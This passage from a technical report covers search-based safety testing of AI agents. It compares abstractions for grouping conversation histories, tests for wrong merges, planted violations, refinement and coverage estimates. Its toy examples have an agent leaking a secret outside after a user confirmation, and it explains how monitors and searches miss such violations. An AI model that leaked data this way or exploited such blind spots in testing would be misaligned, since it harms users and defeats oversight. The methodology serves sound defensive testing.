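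RSD is a history's distance from itself, so it measures how much two independent runs from the same point disagree. If RSD is 0.1, the next actions of two runs contradict each other at most 10% of the time.

The team trained agents by rewarding them for low RSD. In seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the agents' progress then varied less between runs, relative to its average. The largest reduction was 50.5%. The exception was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, where relative variation rose by 14.2%, partly because the agent began to fail more consistently on one task. Final progress improved in all eight combinations. The evidence is fairly thin, with eight tasks per benchmark and eight runs per task for the models in the main comparison.

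RSD was built to measure and improve consistency, not to guide a search. Its underlying distance between two different histories can be positive before anyone has seen a violation, which might help in forming cells. But the distance compares two runs step by step, which would lead to over-splitting. For example, if one run books a hotel and then a flight, and the other books them in the opposite order, the first two steps both count as contradictions.

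A search that used RSD to choose where to continue would also favour harmless variety. A step where the agent picks at random between two harmless tools adds about 0.5 to the score, because the judge labelled every sampled pair of different tools a contradiction. A step where the agent refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time and otherwise complies adds only about 0.04.

The judgments also depend on which model makes them. Four other language models agreed with GPT-4.1 on at least 95% of sampled pairs, but a smaller model trained to detect contradictions agreed on only 41.6%.

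### With no violation, every distance is zero

Reward-based distances fail more severely when the reward marks only violations and none has occurred. Every observed reward difference is then zero. If we also set every distance on the right-hand side to zero, the result is zero again:

0 + γ · 0 = 0

So zero is a solution, and it is the only one because each round of the calculation brings any two candidate solutions closer together by a factor of γ. All histories therefore share one cell. A search that starts with this abstraction tries every turn from the empty history, drops every result that isn't a violation, and stops, so it can find only violations that are a single turn away.

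Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states and one action, in which only one reward might be positive. If that reward is zero, all four states are bisimilar. This is correct for a system without rewards, but a tester who has seen no violation doesn't know whether the agent is such a system.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong state the problem as a bound on the policy-relative distance. With a weight of 1 on rewards, no two states can be further apart than

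1/(1 − γ) · (largest difference in expected reward under the policy)

For deterministic transitions and a policy with a stable long-run distribution of states, they also prove that the average distance equals the average reward difference times the same factor, which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Suppose one state in 10,000 earns the reward. Two randomly chosen states then differ in reward about 0.02% of the time, so their average distance is 0.002. A network trained to reproduce these distances could place every history at nearly the same point and still have a small average error, even after the search had found its first violations.

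The distance with a maximum over all turns doesn't depend on a policy in this way. If the tester knew the true rewards, the distance would be positive wherever some sequence of turns led to a violation. But a tester who estimates the rewards from runs without violations still gets a distance of zero.

### Distant violations disappear

A known violation can still vanish through discounting. Consider a history that needs 30 preparatory turns before a final turn breaks the rule, and another from which no violation can ever follow. With γ = 0.9, the distance between them is

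0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

A tester who merges histories closer than 0.05 puts the two histories in the same cell. If the search has already kept the one that cannot lead to a failure, it discards the one that can. The distance shrinks further when the agent is less likely to grant the final request. With ten preparatory turns and a 10% chance that the agent grants the request, the distance is 0.1 · 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.035, so the same threshold merges these histories too.

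Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 helps, since 0.99³⁰ is about 0.74 while 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. But errors at each step can then accumulate to as much as 100 times their size instead of 10, and the calculation needs about 459 rounds instead of 44 for the same precision. A lower threshold also helps, but only if the estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a distance of 0.04 from zero.

Tests with a turn limit don't need discounting. The tester can set γ = 1 and run the recursion once for each remaining turn, so a violation on the last permitted turn counts as much as one on the next turn. The cells then have to record how many turns remain. Estimation errors from later turns are also no longer discounted, so they can add up over the whole run.

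### Ordinary users rarely ask

The policy-relative distance has another weakness when the policy describes ordinary use. If users ask for an outside post once in a thousand turns, the expected reward on any turn is at most 0.001, so by the bound above the histories (*secret*, *confirm*) and (*secret*) are at most 0.01 apart. With a maximum over turns, they were 1.81 apart. The policy-relative distance would merge them, although a tester could cause a violation after (*secret*, *confirm*) with a single request.

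More data from ordinary users would only make the estimate of this small distance more precise. The tester needs a policy that often makes the requests an attacker would make. Rosas's method allows this because it replaces a worst-case error, which is often hard to compute, with an average over a distribution of states and actions that the designer can choose. A tester could give most of the weight to adversarial turns, but would still have to come up with those turns.

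### Repairs and their price

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong studied these failures in Deep Bisimulation for Control, which learns to place states at policy-relative distances from one another. They found that the learned distances could also explode. In a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, the distances kept growing until the researchers capped the size of the state representations. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, every method failed without an extra reward for surprising events, and the bisimulation method also needed the cap.

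Rewarding surprise separates histories before the first violation, but only for a while. The reward is the error in predicting the next state, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong expect it to fade as predictions improve. In their tasks, the agent should have found the real reward by then. In a safety search that still has no violation, the distances between histories would shrink towards zero again. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also added an inverse-dynamics objective, which gives some protection against this collapse but can drop information about things the tester doesn't control. They warn that discarding seemingly irrelevant information could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

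*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu et al., February 2026) proposes replacing observed rewards with random draws from a learned prediction. The prediction always has some uncertainty, so two draws usually differ and the bisimulation distance can't collapse to zero. The method explored better than recent alternatives in simulated robot tasks and mazes.

Distances that are provably positive can still be uninformative. If the network predicts a reward of zero with standard deviation σ for every history, the average absolute difference between two draws is 2σ/√π for every pair of histories, including two copies of the same one. With σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, all the distances come to about 1.1. A threshold of 0.05 would then merge no histories, whereas distances of zero would merge all of them. Any useful differences have to come from what the network has learned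 about rewards, and before the first violation there may be nothing to learn.

Contrastive training avoids collapse without using rewards. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to predict the representation of the next state. The training pulls the prediction towards the actual next state and pushes it at least a set distance away from other states in the same run. The paper proves that, in a deterministic system, a perfect result preserves the effects of every action. But the proof assumes that the training data contains every combination of state and action, which a tester doesn't have. The training may also push apart two equivalent histories because both occurred in the same run.

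Using the maximum over all of the tester's turns fixes the problem with ordinary users, but it takes many tries when the agent is random. With 50 prepared turns, each tried 100 times after each history, comparing two histories by a single turn takes 10,000 tries. Sampling error also inflates the maximum. If the agent complies half the time with every turn after both histories, the largest of the 50 measured differences in compliance rate will average about 0.18, although the true difference is zero. And the maximum covers only turns on the tester's list.

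Richer labels are probably the most useful repair for a safety search. The tester labels each history with the monitor's state and whether the agent complied with each request, as well as whether the history contains a violation. For the toy agent, partition refinement then starts by separating histories with a secret read from those without one. In the first round, it tries *outside* after the empty history, where the agent refuses, and after (*confirm*), where the agent complies, so it separates these two histories. The tester thus learns that confirmation matters, even though neither attempt breaks the rule. The same round separates (*secret*) from (*secret*, *confirm*), and the grouping is complete after one round instead of two.

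This works because the confirmation affects both harmless and harmful posts. If the agent treated them differently, the harmless attempts might show nothing. Each extra label also splits cells permanently, since refinement never merges histories with different labels. Ten yes-or-no labels give up to 1,024 classes before the algorithm looks even one turn ahead, so the tester still has to decide which differences in the agent's behaviour are worth recording.

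## Testing an abstraction and refining it

When an abstraction merges histories that should stay separate, the search drops the history that would have revealed the mistake. Testers therefore have to look for wrong merges deliberately, for example by comparing histories that share a cell or by planting violations and checking whether the search finds them.

### The same-cell test

The same-cell test has three steps:

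1. Draw two histories at random from one cell.
2. Restore both and send the same turns after each.
3. After every turn, compare the monitor's verdicts and the cells.

The search has to log the histories it drops. Otherwise each cell contains only its representative, and the tester has no second history to compare it with.

If two histories in the same cell lead to different verdicts when continued in the same way, they aren't bisimilar. Leading to different cells is a weaker sign, because it proves that a transition isn't exact but the difference may be irrelevant. For example, a signature that records only whether a run has reached three turns merges (*public*) with (*public*, *public*). One more turn puts them in different cells, although they lead to the same violations.

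Even different verdicts can be harmless. In the confirmation example, the test would separate (*secret*) from (*confirm*), but a search can safely merge them because both are equally far from a violation. A failed test is therefore a reason to examine the cell and check whether the second history has its own equally short route to a violation.

Suppose the tester compares 60 independent pairs and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. The 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is therefore about 5%. Pairs from the same few branches of a search are not independent, so they give a weaker bound.

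The bound applies only to histories and turns drawn the same way as in the test. For example, suppose every history in a cell contains a secret read and half also contain a confirmation. The test draws turns at random from a list of 50, only one of which is an outside post. Two random histories differ in confirmation half the time, but the difference shows only when the test draws the outside post, which happens one time in 50. The disagreement rate is therefore 1%, and a test of 60 pairs finds no disagreement 55% of the time. If the tester always sends the outside post, half the pairs disagree.

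Rare histories are harder to detect. In the earlier example of a cell with 50 histories, just one could lead to a violation, and only in 2% of tries. About 4% of random pairs contain that history and a different one, so even with the right turn, fewer than one pair in 1,000 produces a disagreement. A test with 60 pairs would detect a disagreement less than 5% of the time.

Turns from known violations make better tests than randomly chosen turns. The tester can cut a known violation after each turn, find another history in the same cell as the history before the cut, and continue it with the violation's remaining turns. This tests the merges that would have mattered for a real violation, but it may miss merges that matter for other kinds of violation.

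Two runs from the same history can also differ when the agent is stochastic, so comparing compliance rates over many repeats of each turn is better than comparing single runs.

One bad cell can also go unnoticed in a result for the whole abstraction. With eight cells, the tester needs 99 clean pairs in each, or 792 in total, to establish a 5% bound for all of them at once with 95% confidence. With hundreds of cells, it makes sense to start with those that known violations pass through and those where the search has dropped the most histories.

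A test with too few pairs should count as inconclusive. For this reason, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether a new version of an agent has become worse, uses the verdicts pass, fail and inconclusive. If a tester can accept a disagreement rate of at most 2%, 60 clean pairs are inconclusive and a pass requires 149 clean pairs.

*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) describes the same gap in ordinary software testing. Testers often assume that a system behaves uniformly over some set of inputs, and a finite set of tests establishes correctness only under such assumptions. Random sampling finds errors with high probability if they are dense enough, but it can miss a rare error, and a single error is enough for an attacker.

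### Planted violations

Planted violations test the whole search, whereas the same-cell test examines one merge at a time. To plant a violation, the tester can put a small program between the agent and its simulated tools. The program passes everything through until a chosen condition holds, then replaces the agent's refusal with the forbidden call. The tester then knows that a violation exists, what leads to it and how many turns it takes.

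The conditions should cover different kinds of memory as well as different depths:

| Kind | Planted condition | Abstraction likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The channel was opened after the secret read | Set of tools called |
| Argument | The agent read one particular file | Tool names |
| Permission | The user confirmed at any earlier point | Last three messages |
| Count | This is the third transfer | Whether any transfer has occurred |
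| Repetition | The agent has already refused this request once | Successful tool calls only |

Someone who hasn't seen the signature should choose which conditions to plant. If the designer plants only conditions that the signature records, the search will probably find them all, and the test will reveal little about conditions the designer overlooked.

Small changes to existing code or instructions can produce more natural faults. Păsăreanu and colleagues planted an error in one program by making a counter increase by 2 instead of 1, and in another by reversing a comparison. Bhardwaj lists similar changes for agents, such as removing an instruction from the prompt, removing a tool or truncating the context. Removing a prohibition may not lead to any violation, so the tester first has to confirm that a violation exists and find a route to it.

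Old violations are another source. Magma, a collection of programs for comparing fuzzers, puts 138 known bugs back into newer versions of nine programs. An agent's developers can do the same by restoring the instruction or tool code that caused a violation they have fixed.

Each abstraction should get the same budget, including any model calls used to label histories and the time spent restoring them. A search without an archive, which restarts from the empty history each time, is a useful baseline. The tester should also repeat every search with several seeds, since one seed accounted for the whole difference in alerts between Bhatt and colleagues' two signatures. Even ten seeds are few, because an abstraction that misses a planted violation in all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%.

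The tester also needs to plant enough violations to rank the abstractions reliably. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee et al., 2026) ranked fuzzers by the bugs they found on one random half of a set of test programs and again on the other half. The two rankings agreed only weakly on Google's FuzzBench platform and moderately on Magma, even though each fuzzer had 20 runs of 23 hours on every program. A tester can make the same check by splitting the planted violations into random halves and ranking the abstractions on each. If the rankings often differ, the tester needs more violations before choosing an abstraction.

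When a search misses a planted violation, the tester can find out why by replaying the known route. After each turn, the tester looks up the representative of the current cell and sends the remaining turns from it. If the violation doesn't follow, the search may have dropped the history it needed, and the representative and the route's history up to that turn are a candidate pair for refinement. If the violation follows from a representative on the route, the abstraction kept a path to it that the search didn't take, so a larger budget or a better choice of cells might help.

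Planted faults can reveal large gaps in existing tests. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) planted faults in the code that handles ten agents' interactions with the language model. On average, the agents' own tests missed about two-thirds of these faults.

A good score on planted faults is weaker evidence about real faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 faulty programs written by language models. Tests chosen to catch planted faults did only slightly better than tests chosen for code coverage, and neither kind reliably triggered the difficult faults. Bhardwaj also acknowledges that nobody has tested at scale whether catching simple changes to an agent predicts catching complex failures.

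### Different abstractions in parallel

Planted violations cover only the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant. Searching the unmodified agent with different abstractions can reveal other kinds, because histories that one abstraction merges into a single cell may have separate cells in another. For each real violation, the tester records which searches found it.

The comparison needs a control because two searches with the same abstraction and different seeds will also find different violations. If searches with signatures A and B each find four violations that the other misses, but two runs with A differ by just as much, the result isn't evidence that the choice of signature matters.

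The abstractions should also differ in what they leave out. The *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023) compared fuzzers by their coverage on a range of programs. Two that shared an underlying architecture had a similarity score above 0.99 out of 1, while libFuzzer scored about 0.93 against fuzzers of the AFL family. Running two such similar fuzzers together adds little more than running one of them twice with different seeds. In an agent search, the set of tools called and the order of tools called both omit the user's confirmation, so it would be better to pair one of them with an abstraction that labels messages.

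The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many violations both have missed. Suppose search A finds 12 violations, search B finds 10, and 6 are the same. A found 6 of B's 10, so if the two searches are independent, A finds about 60% of all violations. The estimated total is then 12/0.6 = 20. Together the searches have found 16, so about 4 remain unfound.

This estimate is usually too low. Violations that are easy for one search to find tend to be easy for the other, which increases the overlap. The estimate also leaves out violations that need a turn on neither search's list, or that their shared monitor doesn't recognise.

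A violation found only by searching with A can also help improve B. The tester can replay the route to the violation, compute B's cells along the way, and look for a history that a search with B would have dropped in favour of one that doesn't lead to a violation. These two histories are the same kind of pair that a failed same-cell test produces.

### Two kinds of refinement

Refinement turns such pairs into new distinctions. The best-known method in program verification, *counterexample-guided refinement*, starts from a different kind of mistake. It uses an over-approximation, such as the graph of all may transitions:

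1. Look for a path to an error in the graph.
2. Check whether the real system can follow that path.
3. If it can, report the error. If it can't, add a distinction that removes the path and start again.

If no path to an error remains in the abstraction, the system is safe. This method uses false alarms to refine the abstraction. But the only possible failure in an archive search is a missed violation, which leaves no path to examine.

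Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore refine the abstraction wherever a transition isn't exact. In their small program with one variable, the step from location D to location E adds 1 to x, and the abstraction records only whether x is below 2. x is below 2 after the step if and only if it was below 1 before. The abstraction doesn't record whether x was below 1, so a theorem prover can't show that the step is exact. The method adds "x is below 1" to the abstraction and repeats the search.

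The check takes at most two calls to the theorem prover for each transition the search explores. Building the graph of may transitions in advance can take 2ⁿ · n · 2 calls for each program transition, where n is the number of distinctions. With ten distinctions, that is 20,480 calls.

Theorem 2 in their paper gives two guarantees for repeated refinement with breadth-first search:

- In some round, the search reaches every combination of the checked properties that the real system can reach. If an error is reachable, the method therefore reports it eventually.
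- If the reachable part of the system has finitely many bisimulation classes, some round produces a structure bisimilar to the whole system.

The method may not detect that it has reached this point. In one example, x and y both start at 0, and the program keeps adding x to y as long as y is not negative. The program never leaves its first state, but refinement keeps adding distinctions such as "y + x ≥ 0" and "y + 2x ≥ 0", which matter only for states the program can't reach. The same happened with a component of NASA's spacecraft-control software until the team added the fact that two counters never go below zero. Refinement then finished in two rounds. A tester can similarly waste effort on features that matter only in situations the agent never enters.

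### A finer abstraction can lose a violation

A new round can miss a state that an earlier one reached, even though Theorem 2 guarantees that some round will reach everything. Păsăreanu and colleagues give an example with six locations, A to F, and one variable, x. The first search records the location and whether x is at least 3. The refined search also records whether x equals 1.

| Location | Values of x in the first search | Values of x in the refined search |
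|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0 | 0, 1 |
| E | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |
| F | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |

The refined search keeps C with x = 1, which the first search had merged with C and x = 0. A run through this state reaches E with x = 3. When another run reaches E with x = 4, the refined search drops it because both values are at least 3 and neither equals 1. The refined search would therefore miss an error that occurs only at F with x = 4, even though the first search would find it.

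A refined signature can do the same in an agent search. The search may keep a new kind of history, and a continuation of that history may fill a later cell first. The search then drops the history that led to a violation last time. A tester who discards the old results and reruns the search might conclude that the violation is gone.

When refining an abstraction, the tester should keep old findings and old cells. The tester should store every violation with its full sequence of turns and replay it whenever the agent changes. The representatives from the earlier search should also stay available. When the tester loads them into the new archive, the cell should hold both E with x = 3 and E with x = 4, at least until the search has tried every turn from each. Otherwise, E with x = 4 would occupy the cell and the search would drop E with x = 3.

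The tester can also apply the new abstraction to every logged history, including those the old search dropped. Any history that falls into an empty cell becomes that cell's representative. No new agent runs are needed until the search continues from that history. Bhardwaj similarly computes coverage from stored runs without further model calls.

Refining only part of the abstraction limits the number of new cells. Adding a yes-or-no feature everywhere can turn 100 cells into 200, while adding it only in the cell that failed the same-cell test gives 101. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, the search visits fewer states when cells are split locally, but adding a distinction everywhere gets it sooner to the other places that need it.

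### Refining without a theorem prover

Păsăreanu and colleagues' method uses the program text both to check whether the abstraction is exact and to derive the new distinction. With a language model, the tester has to do both by experiment.

Failed same-cell tests replace failed exactness checks. The original method can stop and declare an error unreachable once every check has succeeded. With a language model, the tester can only report how the pairs were chosen and how many agreed.

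The tester finds the missing distinction by changing one difference between the two histories at a time. Suppose the agent posts outside after (*secret*, *confirm*, *public*) but refuses after (*secret*, "thanks", *public*, *public*). If removing a public read changes nothing but replacing "thanks" with *confirm* makes the agent comply, the confirmation is the feature to add. Rerunning the agent with the changed turns is better than editing the transcript, because an edited transcript may contain answers the agent would never give.

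For long histories, a language model can suggest candidate features, but some will separate the disagreeing pairs by chance. Suppose 20 candidates are irrelevant, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of differing between any two histories. The chance that at least one of them separates every disagreeing pair is 47% with five pairs and 2% with ten. The tester should then check the chosen feature on new pairs and repeat the same-cell test within each new cell.

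Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest a lighter version of their method that needs no prover. It can draw new distinctions from the conditions in a program, the property under test, or facts inferred automatically from the program's runs. For an agent, the corresponding sources are the conditions in its tools' code, the monitor's state, and patterns in recorded runs. A theorem prover can still check the tools, so a tester needs statistical evidence mainly for the model's choices.

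In their survey, Gaudel and colleagues describe another option, *black-box checking*, in which the tester learns a model of an unknown system from its responses and checks the property on that model. They note that some steps take exponential time in the size of the model, and that such testing may assume an upper bound on the number of states. An agent whose behaviour can depend on any phrase in a long history may have no useful bound.

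### A score for state coverage

Many testing tools summarise a search with a coverage score. Bhardwaj's score for state coverage is

C = 1 − exp(−n/λ)

where n is the number of distinct abstract states that the tests reached and λ is the number the tester expects for this class of agent. With λ = 50, reaching 50 cells scores 0.63 and reaching 150 scores 0.95, whatever the cells contain. If the agent really has 50 cells, a search that visits all of them still scores only 0.63.

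A finer abstraction can raise the score without any new test. The original toy agent has 85 histories of at most three turns. If a tester runs all of them and gives each its own cell, the score with λ = 50 is 0.82. Grouping the same runs by the set of turns used gives 15 cells and a score of 0.26, and grouping them by the monitor's three states gives 0.06. The monitor's abstraction scores lowest even though it loses nothing, since its states are safe cells for this agent.

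Setting a separate λ for each abstraction would reduce the problem, but the tester would need a rough estimate of the number of states before testing. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this is circular and proposes calibrating λ on early runs. If those runs come from ordinary use, λ may be far too low for an adversarial search.

Coverage scores can influence whether a company releases an agent. In Bhardwaj's framework, an agent that passes its tests is ready for deployment only if its overall coverage score is high enough. That score is the geometric mean of five scores, for tools, paths, states, extreme argument values and models. Raising the state score from 0.26 to 0.82 by splitting cells would increase the overall score by about 26% if the other four stayed the same.

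Bhardwaj also proposes that higher coverage correlates with finding more faults, and cites the experiments as evidence. Those experiments measure tokens, cost and response times but don't compare coverage with faults found. Runs with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation, and the evaluation didn't include adversarial settings.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited sample. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, treating each test input as an animal and each distinct program behaviour as a species. For an agent, each cell could be a species, with violations in a cell of their own.

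The central idea is that rare species contain most of the information about those still unseen. Let n be the number of samples, S the number of species found, f₁ the number seen exactly once, and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample belongs to a new species is

f₁ / n

For large samples, the Chao1 estimate of the total number of species is

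S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Böhme tested these estimates on a fuzzer exploring the paths through an image-processing library:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

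These numbers are more useful than a bare count because the tester can use them to judge roughly what further searching would find. The early estimate of the total was too high, though. The 4,944 paths found after 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370, but after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimate had fallen to 5,408.

Böhme argues that the chance of finding any new species is an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of failure. This claim covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate, with the probabilities it gives them, so it doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately sends a one-in-a-million sequence.

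The estimates also depend on the abstraction. Suppose a search on the toy agent that needs a confirmation uses the monitor's states as cells, and that four of its ten tries end in "Secret unread" and six in "Secret read". Both cells have appeared more than once, so the estimated chance of finding a new cell is zero. That is correct for this search, which can never reach the violation, but the agent still breaks the rule after (*secret*, *confirm*, *outside*).

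Guided searches violate another assumption, that every sample comes from the same distribution. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) explains that the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. In the toy agent, a violation becomes much more likely once the archive contains (*secret*). According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), the 2021 paper showed that existing estimates greatly understate the remaining risk.

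Researchers haven't settled how to correct this bias. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues describe a recent hypothesis that the bias is smallest when the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The hypothesis needed rigorous testing. A simpler option is to estimate from separate, independent runs with randomly chosen turns. These samples fit the assumption, but the resulting estimate describes what random testing would find rather than what the guided search would find.

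Agent testing also produces far fewer samples than fuzzing. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers one question 15 times. The answers fall into six groups, of which three contain one answer each and two contain two each. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability of an unseen answer is 3/15 = 20%, close to the 21% assigned in the example. If one of the three single answers had matched the most common answer, the estimate would have been 13%.

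The number of unseen groups is much harder to estimate. The example assumes 21 unseen answers with a probability of 1% each, but the Chao1 formula gives only 3²/(2 · 2) = 2.25. A tester with a few dozen runs might get a reasonable estimate of how often new behaviour will appear, but shouldn't trust an estimate of how many kinds of behaviour remain unseen.

### Does coverage predict the faults found?

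Most of the evidence on coverage comes from ordinary software. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. Code coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found. But rankings of the fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found agreed only moderately, so the fuzzer with the most coverage could be among the worst at finding bugs. Results after one hour also didn't agree strongly with those after 23 hours.

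Madadi and colleagues suggest that noise in the bug counts explains much of this disagreement. On FuzzBench, ranking fuzzers by coverage on half of the programs predicted their ranking by bugs on the other half better than ranking them by bugs did. On Magma, the two methods predicted it about equally well. Coverage may therefore be the more practical measure when bugs are very rare, as violations often are.

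Other results are less favourable. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) found that the correlation between coverage and distinct bugs was mostly below 0.60, and on one program the fuzzer with the most coverage didn't find the most bugs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a finding by Inozemtseva and Holmes that coverage isn't strongly correlated with how well a set of tests detects faults once the number of tests is held constant. Larger sets tend to cover more code and find more faults, which can make coverage look more informative than it is.

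Coverage also can't measure whether a test recognises a failure. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) makes this point about the checks that detect memory errors. In an agent search, a faulty monitor can miss every violation without changing the number of cells reached. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) recommends using the discovery of known bugs as the main measure and coverage as a secondary one. A tester can follow that advice in an agent search by planting violations.

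Simple systems can reach high coverage without much testing. *FLARE* (2026), a fuzzer for systems of cooperating agents, found that ordinary runs already achieved basic coverage of individual agents in many cases. *FLARE* attributes this to the simplicity of most of those agents. When all methods score near the maximum, coverage scores don't show which is better.

In all these studies of fuzzers, the program determined what counted as a line or branch, so every fuzzer had the same list to cover. With abstractions, the tester chooses the cells, so a count of 500 under one signature isn't comparable with 50 under another. It is fairer to count cells in the recorded histories from both searches under a third abstraction that guided neither.
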